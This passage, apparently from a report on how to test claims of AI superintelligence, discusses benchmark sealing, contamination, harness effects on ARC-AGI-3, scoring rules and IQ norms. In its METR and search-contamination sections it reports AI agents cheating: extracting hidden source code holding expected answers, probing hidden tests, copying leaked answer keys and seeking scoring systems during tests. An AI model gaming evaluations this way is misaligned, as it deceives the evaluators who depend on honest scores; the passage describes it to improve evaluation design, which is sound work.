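Ten problems give only a rough idea of a system's ability. A score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true success rate of about 56% to almost 100%, and a score of seven with about 35% to 93%. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in the third batch than in the second, but that difference is only about one standard error, and the problems and grading rules had also changed. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes First Proof as probably the most comprehensive picture available to research mathematicians, but says that it hasn't run long enough for meaningful extrapolation.

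The project cannot easily grow. *First Proof* estimates that a typical mathematician might come up with and solve only a few suitable questions a year. Grading also requires experts, because the answers are proofs, and First Proof recruits about three referees per problem. The earlier calculation for separating two fairly similar systems called for 31 well-targeted items. Even if every problem were at exactly the right difficulty, First Proof would need four batches of ten to supply that many, and about 93 referees to grade them.

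The problems also vary widely in difficulty. In the second batch, Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four or five months on their problem, while Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors spent a few hours on another, mostly trying to prove something that turned out to be false. A system gets the same credit for solving either, so its total score depends heavily on which problems are in the batch.

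First Proof can use each problem only once, since it publishes the problems, the human proofs and the AI solutions after every test. Publishing them lets anyone check the grading, but makes it hard to test later systems under the same conditions. For example, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested its system on the third batch after the solutions had come out, so the system had to be kept offline. It also used a language model to compare the results with the published answers, which is a much weaker check than having specialists review the proofs.

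Benchmarks can get larger samples by collecting items from new research papers, as RealMath does. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes two more such benchmarks, LemmaBench and arXivMath. It also mentions Benchmarks in Leipzig, for which 49 mathematicians contributed 100 research-level questions with unique answers. Both approaches lack part of what First Proof offers, either the secrecy of the source or the requirement of a full proof.

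Even a secret problem may not need a new idea. Richard Schwartz based his second-batch problem on his own published proof of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands, but changed the setting so that a system could not simply cite his theorem. Three systems solved the problem by adapting his proof, and some even reused his labels for points and lines without properly crediting him. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI systems generally did best on problems that resembled published results.

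A problem that can be solved by adapting an old proof can still measure useful research ability, because mathematicians adapt old proofs all the time. It is much less suitable for testing a claim of superintelligence. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, whereas someone who didn't know it might need years. A correct answer could therefore reflect an ordinary adaptation or a remarkable discovery.

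Other problems in the same batch gave better evidence about originality. One system solved a question about randomly disturbed equations with a proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on Larry Guth's geometry problem, whose proof used a new way of telling two similar questions apart. The problem had taken Guth about two weeks, working on it a third of the time, so human effort poorly predicted how difficult a problem would be for the systems.

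Before anyone has seen an AI solution, authors write down what they consider new, which helps referees judge such cases. Second-batch referees also commented on the novelty of each solution. Third-batch referees separately scored correctness, exposition and attribution, but not novelty. A test meant to support a claim of superintelligence should also score novelty and have referees name the closest published proof they know.

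## Keeping the items sealed

Sealing means controlling who can see items and answers from the time someone writes them until the test is over. First Proof has to keep each problem secret only until its single test ends. Sealing is harder for testers who want to use a benchmark for years, because every new reviewer and every new system tested is another chance for an item to leak.

An item passes through many hands between its author and the published result.

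| Who sees the item | Available safeguard | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Drafting offline; a confidentiality agreement | Reusing the idea in a talk, a later paper or a new job |
| Reviewer | Showing each reviewer only a few items | A reviewer pasting an item into a chatbot to check it |
| Funder | A contract that denies it the items or the solutions | Pressure over the test's design, or a later change to the contract |
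| Host | Encrypted storage and a log of who opens each file | Copying by someone with permission to open the file |
| Model provider | An agreement to delete queries; trusted hardware | Failed deletions that the tester can't see; flaws in the hardware or software |
| Grader | A marking program on the tester's own computer | Exposure of answers that only a person or a hosted AI model can judge |
| Reader of the results | Publishing only total scores | Working out answers from many repeated scores |

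Grading can expose sealed items, a risk that is easy to overlook. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam used OpenAI's o3-mini to compare each system's answer with the key. This did little harm because they had published those questions anyway. But a tester who graded a private set this way would send both the questions and the answers to a company whose models take the test.

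### The dispute over access to FrontierMath

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not say that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and it got that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December.

Epoch AI later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the statements and solutions of all but a planned hold-out set. Under the agreement, Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

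In the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, critics objected that Epoch AI should have disclosed the funding, and that contributors should have known their work might help an AI company improve its models. Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that AI companies themselves benefit from uncontaminated tests. A commenter urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3.

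Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the hold-out set, which Epoch AI was still developing.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but the critics were right that outsiders had no way to check. A promise not to train on the problems also still allows other uses, such as choosing the model version that scores best on them.

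Epoch AI's remedy was a hold-out set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions made sense when models failed most of the problems. It protects much less now that the best systems solve nearly all of them, because a company with such a system can work out the solutions itself.

The hold-out set is also too small to reveal a modest advantage from access to the solutions. If a system scores about 50%, the gap between its scores on the 50 hold-out problems and the other 250 has a standard error of about 7.7 points. Access would have to add about 15 points for the gap to reach two standard errors.

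### Public, semi-private and private sets

ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems on visual puzzles and simple games, sorts its tasks by who may see them. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize sends the semi-private tasks over the internet to leading commercial models and shows the private ones only to a few trusted parties. Its donors include AI companies, but they get no special access to either protected set.

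The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, and acknowledges that the semi-private ones may leak. The private tasks are for a public contest, and in 2025 ARC Prize scored entries on them only once, after submissions had closed. If contestants could see a score after every attempt, they could work out the correct answers by changing one at a time and checking whether the total rose.

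This arrangement is awkward for studying superintelligence because ARC Prize tests the most capable commercial models on the less protected tasks.

ARC Prize looks for leaks by tracking the gap between scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Developers can easily overfit to public tasks, so if the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. A narrowing gap may also mean that systems have become good enough to solve nearly everything in both sets.

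ARC Prize expects an outside team's public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-2 to be within three percentage points of each other before it verifies the team's result. A score near 50% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so honest submissions will sometimes fail this check by chance.

Retiring old items is the most dependable protection, since a leaked item does no harm once it no longer counts. ARC Prize releases a new version of its test roughly once a year, partly for this reason. LiveBrowseComp, a test of web research, uses only facts from the previous 90 days. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that models with search tools scored about 25 to 40 points lower on it than on the older BrowseComp, although people solved a similar share of both. This suggests that much of the models' success on the older test came from memory.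 A 90-day limit suits questions about recent events but would be very hard to apply to research mathematics, where suitable new results are scarce.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the precaution it gets past, and finds that keeping a test private stops a system only from training on the items themselves. The system may still have read the published case report that a doctor used to write a private question. It may have learned about a discovery that a question asks it to predict, or practised so many similar problems that a new one requires no real reasoning. It may also find the answer during the test.

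### Marker strings and encrypted files

Authors who publish a test, or worry that someone else will, can add a canary string to the file, a long random string that appears nowhere else. Developers who want to keep the test out of their training data can search for the string and delete any document that contains it.

The method depends on developers looking for the marker string and on everyone who copies the test leaving it in. Han, Mankikar and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and the science test GPQA from which other users had removed the string (*Search-Time Data Contamination*, 2025). A model that can recite the string has almost certainly seen a document containing it, but one that can't may still have trained on an altered copy.

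Encrypting a file stops web crawlers from collecting readable questions, but it can't stop someone with the password from posting the contents. Requiring people to request access has the same weakness. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both required this on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models, but other users uploaded open copies there. Han and colleagues also warn that more capable agents may get past simple encryption and access controls by themselves. An agent that can read the instructions can use a password published beside the file.

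### What the model company can see

A tester who has kept a question secret may still have to send it to the company whose model is being tested. ARC Prize requires each such company to agree not to retain its queries, but it cannot directly confirm that they delete everything. This is one reason it calls these tasks "semi-private".

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a rule that it would keep prompts and answers for 30 days. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have meant handing over its private questions, and that some other evaluators also withheld theirs.

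Anthropic has a serious reason for the rule, since some misuse is visible only across many requests. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under the rule, including the new Claude Fable 5.2. Eligible customers can temporarily opt out of retention for their own internal business applications, but it is unclear whether running a public benchmark would qualify. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers store the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. For now, a tester may have to choose between exposing the items and leaving some of the strongest models untested.

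Trusted hardware could make that choice unnecessary. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed running private benchmarks inside an enclave instead of trusting a third party with both the model and the questions.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report a trial of this idea on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The test used safety prompts that no model had ever processed. The method works roughly like this:

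1. One party starts an enclave on a cloud computer.
2. The chip signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software in the enclave.
3. The model's owner and the tester each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to run.
4. The owner sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections.
5. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the results and shuts down.

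The two sides can keep their secrets from each other, but both must trust the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not to conspire against them. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the fingerprint report. AVERI, the outside institute that handled the prompts and judged the outputs, knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model, because some of it was proprietary.

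The trial is good evidence that the technique can work with a commercial model. It is weaker evidence that testers can keep secrets from a company without trusting it, because AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. A separate cloud provider and an independent verification service would make the next trial more convincing.

The model was also small enough to run on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many working together. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than the extra computing overhead, which they put at under 5%. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the gap between demonstrations of this technology and production systems "substantial".

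### Answers found during the test

These arrangements with companies don't help if the system can look up answers during the test. Han and colleagues at Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam, ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three public benchmarks. They flagged a question whenever the agent's sources included what looked like a copy of that benchmark on Hugging Face.

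| Benchmark | Share of questions flagged |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions | 1.0–1.2% |
| GPQA | 1.9–4.2% |

In some of the logs, an agent discarded its own calculation after finding the official answer. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the flagged questions fell by about 15%. If this means 15 percentage points, the copies added about half a point to the total score on Humanity's Last Exam. That is too little to reverse the 2.2-point lead that Han and colleagues give as an example of a small difference between models.

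The true effect could well be larger, because the check covered only one website. When the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores fell on both Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Some of the excluded pages may have contained leaked answers, but others may just have contained useful information.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked beyond Hugging Face to sites such as examination forums and question banks. They used an AI model to judge whether a page an agent visited gave away the answer. Alibaba's Tongyi agent found such pages for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older medical test, but for only three of 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA,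 another older test. A test's age and popularity therefore seem to greatly affect how often agents find its answers online.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, but this estimate is much less certain than the counts. It comes from the 149 questions and appears to rest on comparing those whose search results included a suspicious web address with those whose results did not. The agent scored about 8 points higher on the first group, with a standard error of about 7, and the two groups may not have been equally difficult.

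A search agent may come across an answer by accident. In 2026, AI agents also sought out answer material or scoring systems during evaluations, according to accounts that include METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on an incident involving Hugging Face. Testers used to worry mainly about what people might do with the items before the test, but their threat model, the list of parties a security plan has to protect against, should now also include the system taking the test.

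The tester should keep the answer key and marking program on a machine that the system can't reach, and combine them with the system's answers only after the system has finished. The tester should also record network traffic and file access from outside the system's environment, because a system that has escaped its restrictions could alter its own logs. Angulo and colleagues rightly say that telling a system not to look for answers doesn't prove that it didn't, since the instruction relies on the system's cooperation.

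They also point out that benchmark designers can't certify in advance that no system will find the answers. Access to the answers depends on the system, its tools and what happens in a particular run, so each published score needs its own statement of whether the system had access. Their proposed form allows "unknown" as an entry, which is better than forcing testers to claim a certainty they don't have.

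### Proving that the answers did not change

Readers of a secret test's results also have to trust the testers, who could change an answer after seeing how the systems responded. A commitment lets testers prove later that they did not, without revealing the answer in advance. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different hash.

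*Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes verifiable tests in trusted hardware, requires a hash function that nobody can reverse to recover the text. It also requires that nobody can find two texts with the same hash, which stops a tester from later presenting a different answer that fits the published hash.

Suppose the answer to item 17 is 4071. If the tester publishes the hash of "4071" alone, anyone who knows that the answer has four digits can hash every number from 0000 to 9999 and look for a match. An ordinary computer can do this in a fraction of a second. This works without reversing the hash function, because there are only 10,000 possible answers to try.

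To prevent this, the tester adds a long random string before hashing:

1. Generate a random string of 128 bits and keep it secret.
2. Join the item number, the answer and the random string, then hash the result.
3. Publish the hash, with the date, before the test begins.
4. Run and mark the test.
5. When secrecy is no longer necessary, publish the answer and the random string, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare it.

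Someone trying to guess the answer from the hash now faces 10,000 × 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3.4 × 10⁴². Trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10²³ years. Each item needs its own random string. If all the items share one, revealing a single answer also reveals the string, and each of the other four-digit answers can again be found in at most 10,000 guesses.

The tester should also include the exact question and the marking rule in the hashed text, since a small change to either can turn a failure into a pass. The list of hashes should have exactly one entry per item. Otherwise a dishonest tester could commit to several answers and later reveal whichever suited them.

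A commitment shows only that the answer stayed the same, and an incorrect answer can stay the same too.

### Letting outsiders check a secret test

Keeping the items secret makes errors in the answer key harder to find. FutureHouse and the team at Alibaba could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its organisers had published the questions and answers. Epoch AI announced the errors in FrontierMath only about 18 months after announcing the benchmark. Under the original contract, an outsider would have needed written permission to look for those errors from OpenAI, whose models were taking the test. Outsiders also can't reproduce a score on secret items.

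Testers can publish the items after they retire them. This gives the public the most complete check, and the items no longer need to be secret because they no longer count. But readers may rely on a score for a year or more before anyone outside discovers that the answer key was wrong. Delayed release is therefore better for keeping testers honest over time than for supporting an urgent decision.

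A third-party auditor can examine the whole test before the results come out and rerun it to check the score. But the auditor is one more party who could leak the items, and readers have to trust its judgement and know what it checked. For example, ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its methods and security policy, but not every result. This oversight is useful, but it would not catch a wrong answer in a particular task.

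Publishing a sample of the items lets everyone inspect part of the test straight away. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) present 544 easy prompts from Google that test whether AI models are reliable on simple tasks. They published about 20% of the prompts and kept the rest private. Google also makes some of the models in the ranking, so outsiders have good reason to want to inspect the prompts.

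If specialists checked a random sample of 109 items and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate in the whole test was below 3%. They still would not know which of the hidden items were wrong, and they could not reproduce the full score. The calculation fails if the testers chose the items they thought were best.

Commitments can solve that last problem. The testers publish a hash of every item before a public lottery decides which items they must reveal, so they can't pick a flattering sample or repair the chosen items before anyone sees them. For a claim as large as superintelligence, it would be reasonable to ask for a sample chosen this way when the score comes out, an auditor with access to everything else, and a fixed date for releasing the remaining items.

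## Setting the conditions and scoring the run

A model can get several valid scores on the same test, even if the test is sealed and its answer key is correct. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each item on any attempt. It scores about 50% with one attempt per item, about 94% if it gets four attempts and needs only one success, and about 6% if it must succeed on all four.

Which of these scores matters depends on whether anyone can tell when the model has succeeded. A mathematician with a proof checker can let the model try four times and throw away the failures. A patient who receives four different diagnoses can't tell which to believe, so the strictest score matters for her.

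Testers therefore have to fix several conditions before the run: the number of attempts, the tools the system may use, the time and money it may spend, the harness around it, the help it gets from people, and what happens to its score if it breaks the rules. Human help is easy to miss when people write it into code beforehand. ARC Prize once put as much human knowledge as it could into a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small video games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, this harness scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026, when the best models without such help scored below 1% on the semi-private games.

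### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 turn-based games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine rules the player discovered earlier. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols so knowledge of the world gives little advantage.

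ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games is true of people as a group. About ten members of the public tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. Across all 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

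The score rewards a system for finishing levels in few actions compared with people:

level score = (human baseline / actions used)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. If the baseline is 10, a system that takes 20 actions earns 25% and one that takes 100 earns 1%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline, since it could then earn at most 4%. Later levels carry more weight, so a system that finishes only four levels of a five-level game can score at most 66.7% for that game. The total score is the average over all games.

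### Two scores on the same day

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published the model's scores on the semi-private games under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features of the model's developer, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the older parts of a long conversation (compaction). The scores and costs come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest $1,000.

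| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

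The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is large in every row. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the model scored far higher with the Provider Adapter than it did at any effort setting with the Standard harness.

OpenAI had complained about this effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In it, two employees explain that the official harness of the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The older GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. As the history grew, the harness also dropped the earliest moves. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's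 later results with Astra support the same conclusion.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using one setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Its technical report also gives evidence against special harnesses. With one hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. These results are a good reason to distrust a harness tuned to particular games. They are a much weaker objection to the Provider Adapter, because it supplies general memory features, and every human tester could remember her own thoughts from one move to the next.

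Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8% under the same minimal interface, so these scores can be used to compare the models, and Astra's is much higher. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% under a new harness, which credits the model with the harness's effect.

The 99.9% score is evidence of what Astra can do with memory features that any developer can switch on. It does not show that Astra is better than its rivals, because their usual scores come from the other harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it ran with a harness from Nvidia. ARC Prize declines to call Astra AGI based on either score, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

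The 99.9% and 62.7% figures are both less precise than they look. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run without averaging. The six Provider Adapter runs average 98.3%, so 99.9% is the best of six similar results, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The choice of 55 games alone could give the 62.7% figure a standard error of up to about 6.5 points.

A spending limit could also have changed the result. ARC Prize's policy limits semi-private runs to $10,000 each, but all 12 runs in the table cost more. With a strict limit of $20,000, Astra would have completed four of the six Provider Adapter runs and none of the Standard ones. The better harness was usually cheaper because the model had to reconstruct less of what it had already worked out.

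### Whether a human scale can show more than human performance

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The score barely reflects this margin because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps each level at 1.15, which a system reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. A successor that needed half as many actions as Astra would still score about 100%.

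The bonus above 1 can only make up for poor play on another level of the same game. If a system earns the full bonus on the first four levels of a five-level game, the online rules let it take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%. The formula in the technical report squares the cap, which raises the bonus to 1.32 and allows about 68% more actions. Testers should settle such details before scoring any system.

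A forum critic, momom2, objects that this scoring prevents measurement of superhuman performance and amounts to little more than a pass or fail against people. The first point is correct, but the second goes too far, since Astra's scores with the Standard harness range from 17.5% to 62.7% and so give more information than a pass or fail would.

The raw action counts leave more room to distinguish the strongest systems, and ARC Prize deserves credit for reporting them. But they also have a limit, because every level has a shortest solution. Two very strong systems that both play close to that minimum would have similar counts.

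The human baseline is also modest for a claim about superintelligence, because it describes a typical successful member of the public rather than the best players. ARC Prize has recorded the fewest actions that any tester needed on each level, which would make a tougher standard. Evaluators could also recruit skilled puzzle players.

Even then, people and models play under different pressures. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score penalises actions but not thinking time. The human testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each one they finished, so they had good reason to save time but little reason to save moves. A person might press a key just to see what happens, while a model can reason at length first. This may explain some of Astra's advantage in actions. It would be fairer to pay people for using few actions and let them think as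 long as they liked.

### When the system breaks the rules

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability on a different human scale. Its 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes in half its attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that this does not measure how long the system can keep running. In item response theory terms, human working time stands in for an item's difficulty.

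In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate this figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

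| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | None stated |

If the lowest figure is right, Sol would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If the highest is right, it could do half of the tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

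METR considers none of these estimates robust, and each has a different weakness. Counting cheating as failure treats a model that took a shortcut as if it couldn't do the work. Counting it as success gives a model credit for software engineering when it found the answer file, and puts the estimate far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong system. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

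Even 11.3 hours may overstate what Sol can do without cheating, because any successful cheating that METR failed to detect counts as a success in all three estimates. A more capable system may be better at hiding its cheating, so this problem could grow as the scores become more important.

METR's standard method has an advantage because it was in place before anyone saw Sol's results. A tester who chose the treatment afterwards could pick almost any answer between half a day and several weeks. The tester should also publish the score under the other treatments, close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. The wording of the instructions needs testing too, because METR believes it can influence how often a model cheats.

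### Easy questions and repeated attempts

A 50% time horizon is also a poor measure of reliability, since a system with an 11-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length. Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests whether models can be trusted on much simpler work. One of its 544 prompts requires counting how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another requires identifying the colours of certain letters in a neon sign.

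The prompts form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes each family as a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five passed 96% to 98% of single attempts, and each solved every family at least once. When they had to pass all the variants consistently over repeated runs, their average fell to 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4%.

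Repetition accounts for much of the drop. If a model passes 97% of attempts and its failures are random, it passes four in a row 89% of the time. Running each prompt in a family four times makes 16 attempts, and the model passes all 16 only 61% of the time. The real average is well above 61%, which suggests that failures cluster in certain families. A model with a 97% pass rate would fail about 65 of the exam's 2,176 attempts. If its family score were 85.8%, all those failures would fall in about 19 families, and it would pass every attempt in the other 117.

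The clusters also help explain how a model can prove difficult theorems and still fail these prompts. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helps much less with it than with text and symbols. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture can get the answer wrong even if its reasoning is correct. Most tests of advanced mathematics would not expose this weakness, because they present the problem in text.

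The exam does not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so the prompts have the same bias as other adversarially filtered items. They also chose prompts on which a failure would look absurd. People aren't perfectly consistent either, so a fair comparison would have them answer the same families of prompts repeatedly, including when they are tired or bored.

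A few miscounted mugs would not refute a claim of superintelligence, since brilliant people make silly mistakes too, but such errors matter when the system has to work alone for a long time. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and doesn't notice and repair its mistakes, will complete a 100-step project without an error only about 37% of the time. Anyone who claims that a system outperforms experts across nearly all intellectual tasks should therefore report its consistency on easy tasks as well as its best results on hard ones, and give human figures for both.

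### What a score report should contain

A reader should be able to tell from a score report what happened and whether another tester could repeat it. Astra's best result with the Standard harness provides example entries.

| Entry | What to state | Astra with the Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact model and effort setting | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort |
| Harness | What it remembers and adds | Model keeps only the notes it chooses |
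| Tools and human help | Everything available, including advice built into code | No code execution or web search by default |
| Limits | Time, actions and money | Five times the human baseline in actions per level |
| Attempts | Number of runs, and how they combine into the score | One run |
| Items | Number and type | 55 semi-private games |
| Score and uncertainty | Variation between items and between runs | 62.7%, standard error up to about 6.5 points from the choice of games; variation between runs unknown |
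| Human comparison | Who took part, and under what conditions | Median first-time player among those who finished each level |
| Cost | Total, including failed runs | $26,098 for the run |
| Rule-breaking | The rule, the number of cases, and the score under each treatment | None mentioned |
| Failures | Which items, and why | Public replays of the games |

A software crash and a wrong answer can look the same in the score, so a report should give the number of crashes separately to let readers judge how much they affected the result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks tasks that a model did not finish as incorrect. ARC Prize's testing policy also allows it to leave out a whole effort setting when repeated timeouts prevent a reliable run, as long as it says so. Either choice can be reasonable, but the first lowers the model's score and the second removes the score for that setting.

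The report should also name anyone who could have changed or blocked it. Under METR's agreement with OpenAI, the company had to review and approve the post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

Finally, a published score needs a date and a record of revisions. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it. The hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and Sol's score on the ExploitBench benchmark rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure used an effort setting that customers can't buy. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed whenever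 they revise one.

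## Reporting the result as an IQ, and other scales

Few people will work through a score report with eleven entries, so headlines often reduce an AI system's result to one familiar number, an IQ. An IQ is a norm-referenced score, meaning that it gives a test-taker's rank within a reference population. Saying that a system has an IQ of 136 is therefore a claim about how many people in that population it outranks, and the claim can be no more reliable than the data on those people.

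### How a rank becomes an IQ

The publisher of an IQ test first gives it to a norming sample, a group of people who together resemble the wider population. The publisher ranks their raw scores and converts each rank to a position on a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is how many standard deviations above the mean a person would be if scores followed a normal curve and the person's rank stayed the same. Someone who outscores 84% of the sample has a z of 1 and an IQ of 115. The conversion produces the bell shape, so a 15-point gap near the top need not reflect the same difference in ability as a 15-point gap in the middle. An IQ of 150 also doesn't mean that a person is one and a half times as intelligent as the average person.

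| IQ | People at or above it | Expected number in a sample of 2,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 in 6 | 349 |
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 50 |
| 145 | 1 in 741 | 3 |
| 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 0.07 |
| 171 | 1 in a million | 0.002 |
| 195 | 1 in 8.2 billion | 0.0000003 |

The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, one of the best-known IQ tests, had a norming sample of 2,200 people. A random sample of that size has a 93% chance of containing nobody above 160. The publisher also compares people only with their own age group, which had at most 200 members, so a typical group would contain nobody above 145.

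Even the three people we would expect above 145 are a weak basis for a norm. If three people in the sample reach a certain raw score, the true share of the population that would reach it could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 250. The raw score that the publisher labels 145 might then correspond to an IQ between about 140 and 152. Above that score, publishers have to assume that the curve continues in the same shape.

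The number of people also limits how high the IQ scale can go. The highest-ranking of 8.2 billion living humans would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 250 would mean one person in about 10²³, trillions of times the number alive, so no rank among living people could correspond to it. If a system outranked everyone, its IQ could only be reported as "above 195", whether it was slightly better than the best person or vastly better.

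### Tests for one person in a million

People have tried to build IQ tests for scores this high. In 1985 the magazine *Omni* printed the Mega Test, 48 very hard puzzles that Ronald Hoeflin wrote to identify people at the one-in-a-million level. Readers could work on it at home for as long as they liked.

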